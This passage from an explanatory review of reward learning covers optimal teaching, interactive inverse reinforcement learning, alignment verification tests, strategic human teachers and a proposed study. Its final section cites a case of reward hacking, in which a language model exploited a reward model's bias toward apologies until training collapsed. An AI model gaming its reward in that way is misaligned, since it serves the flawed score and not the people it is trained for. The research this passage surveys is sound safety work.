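The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most in one example, because each one compares the teacher's choice with many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons are strictly better than any other kind under a mild condition. A demonstration can show which route the driver likes best, but it can't show which of the other two she would take if that route were closed, whereas asking her to compare those two can.

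Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. Each pair of possible paths in an environment gives a difference in feature totals. If a second environment has a difference that no combination of those from the first can produce, then some false weights fit everything the teacher could ever show in the first environment but fail in the second. For example, feedback from a map with no toll roads can't determine the driver's toll weight.

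Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback. In both steps, it greedily picks whatever adds the most new limits. Like Brown and Niekum, the researchers justify greedy selection by submodularity, which means that each addition helps less as the collection grows. They generated 50 versions of a grid world and 50 of a maze with lava, and kept 10 of each for testing. The learner had zero regret on the unseen grids with every kind of feedback, and close to zero on the unseen mazes. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random left more regret in every case and covered only a small fraction of the limits.

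HSCOT needed few environments to do this, averaging 4.3 grids or 5.5 mazes with demonstrations and 5.8 grids or 12 mazes with emergency stops. Emergency stops still beat comparisons in the mazes when a computer chose the feedback at random. People stop a robot when it's about to enter lava, which is what the learner needs to know about, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch lava.

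These results show what an error-free teacher could achieve if she knew the true reward and all the training environments. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. A strategic teacher could permanently rule out the true weights with a single misleading choice.

### Letting the learner change the roads

A learner may be able to create informative situations itself. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a learner that commits to a policy before the person acts. In one of their simulations, the person steers a cart through a 7-by-7 maze with three hidden prizes, and the learner controls which doors are open. Each choice of doors creates a new maze, and the person's route through it gives new evidence about where the prizes are.

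Suppose the learner could hold up traffic on the main road to the station. If the driver made no mistakes, she would stay on that road until it was three minutes slower than the back streets, because avoiding six turns is worth three minutes to her. The learner could add a few seconds of delay at a time until she switched, then calculate her penalty of 0.5 per turn.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for any reward that depends only on the situation, some environment exists where the person's best behaviour reveals the reward completely, apart from its scale and an added constant. The proof requires that the learner can create any environment, which they admit is a very strong assumption, and that the person responds perfectly. The right environment depends on the true reward, so the learner can't choose it at the start. But it can test a particular guess in one round by building the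 environment that would confirm it.

In practice, the learner can also work out the reward by trial and error. The algorithm picks a reward that fits all the person's responses so far, acts on it, and uses the next response to rule out more rewards. In the maze and a set of random environments, its regret was well below that of a learner that saw the person in only one environment. A Bayesian version had a similar advantage when people made occasional mistakes, even though the single-environment learner kept receiving new demonstrations.

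A driver who wanted to appear to have a penalty of 0.67 could defeat the traffic test by staying on the main road until it was four minutes slower. She would lose up to 1 unit of reward on the slowest mornings, so the test at least makes her give up some reward to exaggerate. But if the car will use the weights for years, she may decide the loss is worth it.

### Do different kinds of feedback agree?

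If a learner infers the same weights from drives, comparisons and corrections, it probably hasn't misunderstood any one of them badly. Suppose the driver exaggerated her dislike of turns while driving, and the learner inferred a penalty of 0.67. The designer then asks whether she would accept five extra turns to save three minutes. She says yes, but the inferred weights predict that she would refuse.

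If she answers as inconsistently as she drives, the designer needs more than one answer. With β = 1, she would accept the turns 62% of the time, while the weights predict 42%. The designer would need about 45 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the conflict, still far fewer than the 220 mornings needed to compare her driving with and without a learner.

Comparing the weights inferred from a teacher's answers with those inferred from her driving is a useful check only if she answers more naturally than she drives. If she exaggerates in the same way in both, the two sets of weights would agree perfectly and still be wrong. An honest teacher may also give inconsistent feedback, for example because she holds a competent robot to a higher standard when correcting it. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback is right.

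### What a short exam can certify

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) consider a machine that has already learned a reward. They want a "driver's test" that a person could give any machine to check whether it will act as she wants. They define a machine as exactly aligned with her in an environment if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under hers.

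The limits from the driver's four trips can serve as such a test. She would ask the machine whether it prefers the main road to the station, and whether it would accept five extra turns to save three minutes. If a machine's reward depends only on minutes and turns, and it answers yes to both questions, it will drive all four trips correctly. Each yes must reflect a strict preference, because a machine with all its weights at zero would rate the right and wrong routes equally.

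Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient exact test exists if the machine acts optimally for its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the tester. The tester can read the machine's weights, sample its rewards or values, or ask which of two paths it prefers. In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a goal without falling in the water, and two questions are enough to test it. The first checks that it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the second that it would rather walk on land than in water.

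Watching what a machine does can't provide the same certainty. If two actions are equally good by its own reward, it may pick the right one during the test and the wrong one afterwards. The exception is when a tester can build any environment and inspect the machine's whole policy there. She then needs only two specially designed environments to check a rational machine, to within a chosen error, in every environment with the same possible situations and reward.

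All of this assumes that the tester knows her own reward exactly. When she doesn't, Brown and colleagues build the test from her answers to questions about pairs of paths. In a driving simulation with simulated answers, the best tests classified machines with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed six of the 100 questions used to build it. In a first pilot, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate.

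The test can show only that the machine matches the driver's answers used to build the test. If she exaggerates her dislike of turns in those answers too, a machine with a penalty of 0.67 will pass and a machine with her true penalty may fail.

The tests compare as follows:

| Test | What it can detect | What a strategic teacher can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a known reward | Faults in the algorithm, and the harm from known departures | Strategies that the programmer didn't include |
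| Real people, paid by a known formula | Regret and errors in the weights | Aims that matter more to her than the payment |
| Recording her with and without a learner | Changes in behaviour caused by the learner | Her motive, and any strategy she uses both times |
| Predicting held-out behaviour | Poor fit to familiar choices | Consistent exaggeration, and errors about situations she avoids |
| New tasks and environments | Right choices made for the wrong reasons | Errors outside the test, or any error if she also misleads the tester there |
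| Agreement between kinds of feedback | Misreading of one kind | A false preference that she expresses in every kind |
| Verification questions | Conflicts between the machine and the tester's answers | False answers given when the test was built |

### One study that would bear on the whole question

Researchers could combine several of these tests in a navigation game. Each player would receive a private list of how many points she loses for each minute, turn, toll and hill. The numbers would be random, and players would earn money for their points. Players would lose points by taking detours, so the study would measure how much they are willing to give up to teach, which the coloured-tile experiment did not measure.

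In the first round, everyone would make 20 trips without hearing about a learner. In the second, the researchers would divide the players at random into three groups. One group would continue as before, to show how much people change with practice. Another would hear that a machine learner will infer their list from these trips and then drive for them, and these players would earn the machine's points as well as their own. The last group would hear that the machine will also drive for a partner with a different list, which would give these players a reason to exaggerate.

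A literal and a pragmatic learner would then infer weights from the same trips. The researchers would already have fitted both teacher models to data from other players, so that poor settings wouldn't decide the result. Each learner would plan routes on maps that no player had seen. SCOT could help choose maps on which important errors in the weights would change at least one route. The researchers would score each route's regret as a share of the gap in reward between the best and worst routes.

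In a final round, players would watch the machine drive and then teach it again. Half would be switched to the other learner without being told. This would show whether people adapt to the learner they are teaching, which earlier comparisons of literal and pragmatic learners left open.

If the two learners' regrets differ by 0.3 standard deviations, about 90 players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups would take about 175 players in each. The groups in the coloured-tile experiment had about 30 players each.

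| Result on the unseen maps | Conclusion it would favour |
|---|---|
| The literal learner does as well or better when people know about it | Standard IRL is safe with helpful teachers, even if they teach |
| The literal learner does worse when people know about it, and the pragmatic one doesn't | People teach roughly as the model assumes, and a learner should expect it |
| Both learners do worse when people know about them | People teach in ways that neither model captures |
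| Regret is low on familiar trips and high on the new maps | Teachers are getting the right choices from the wrong weights |
| Regret is high only for players with a partner | A designer should look at the teacher's incentives before the learner's algorithm |

The researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase in regret matters. Otherwise, if their study is too small to detect a difference, they could wrongly conclude that the literal learner is safe.

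### From a few weights to large reward models

The reward models used to train chatbots are neural networks with far more parameters than a list of penalties for minutes and turns, but optimising a flawed reward is still dangerous. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this until its training collapsed.

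*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces part of the problem to a mismatch like the one in Tien and colleagues' experiments. A reward model is trained on the outputs of one version of a language model but then used to score later versions, whose outputs are increasingly different. Retraining it with more weight on the examples that resemble current outputs improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, in which several reward models are trained and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty.

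Neither method is designed to detect strategic teaching. If labellers consistently exaggerate a preference, all the reward models will learn the same exaggeration and agree with each other. Giving some examples more weight changes how much each answer counts, but it doesn't change whether the answers reflect the labellers' actual preferences.

The guarantees from SCOT and alignment verification are harder to transfer. They require a list of features that the person and the machine share, and SCOT also needs the best policy for a given reward. Brown and colleagues point out that the features could come from a neural network whose last layer is a weighted sum. With 4,096 such features, a computer could easily recover the machine's weights from at most 4,096 of its rewards. But an exact test also requires the person's weights, and nobody could say how much each of 4,096 unnamed features matters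 to them.

The experiment on awareness would carry over more easily. A company could randomly split labellers into two groups, have both apply the same written scoring rules, and tell only one group how a model will learn from their answers. It could then train a reward model on each group's labels, optimise a language model against each reward model, and score both language models' outputs with the original rules.
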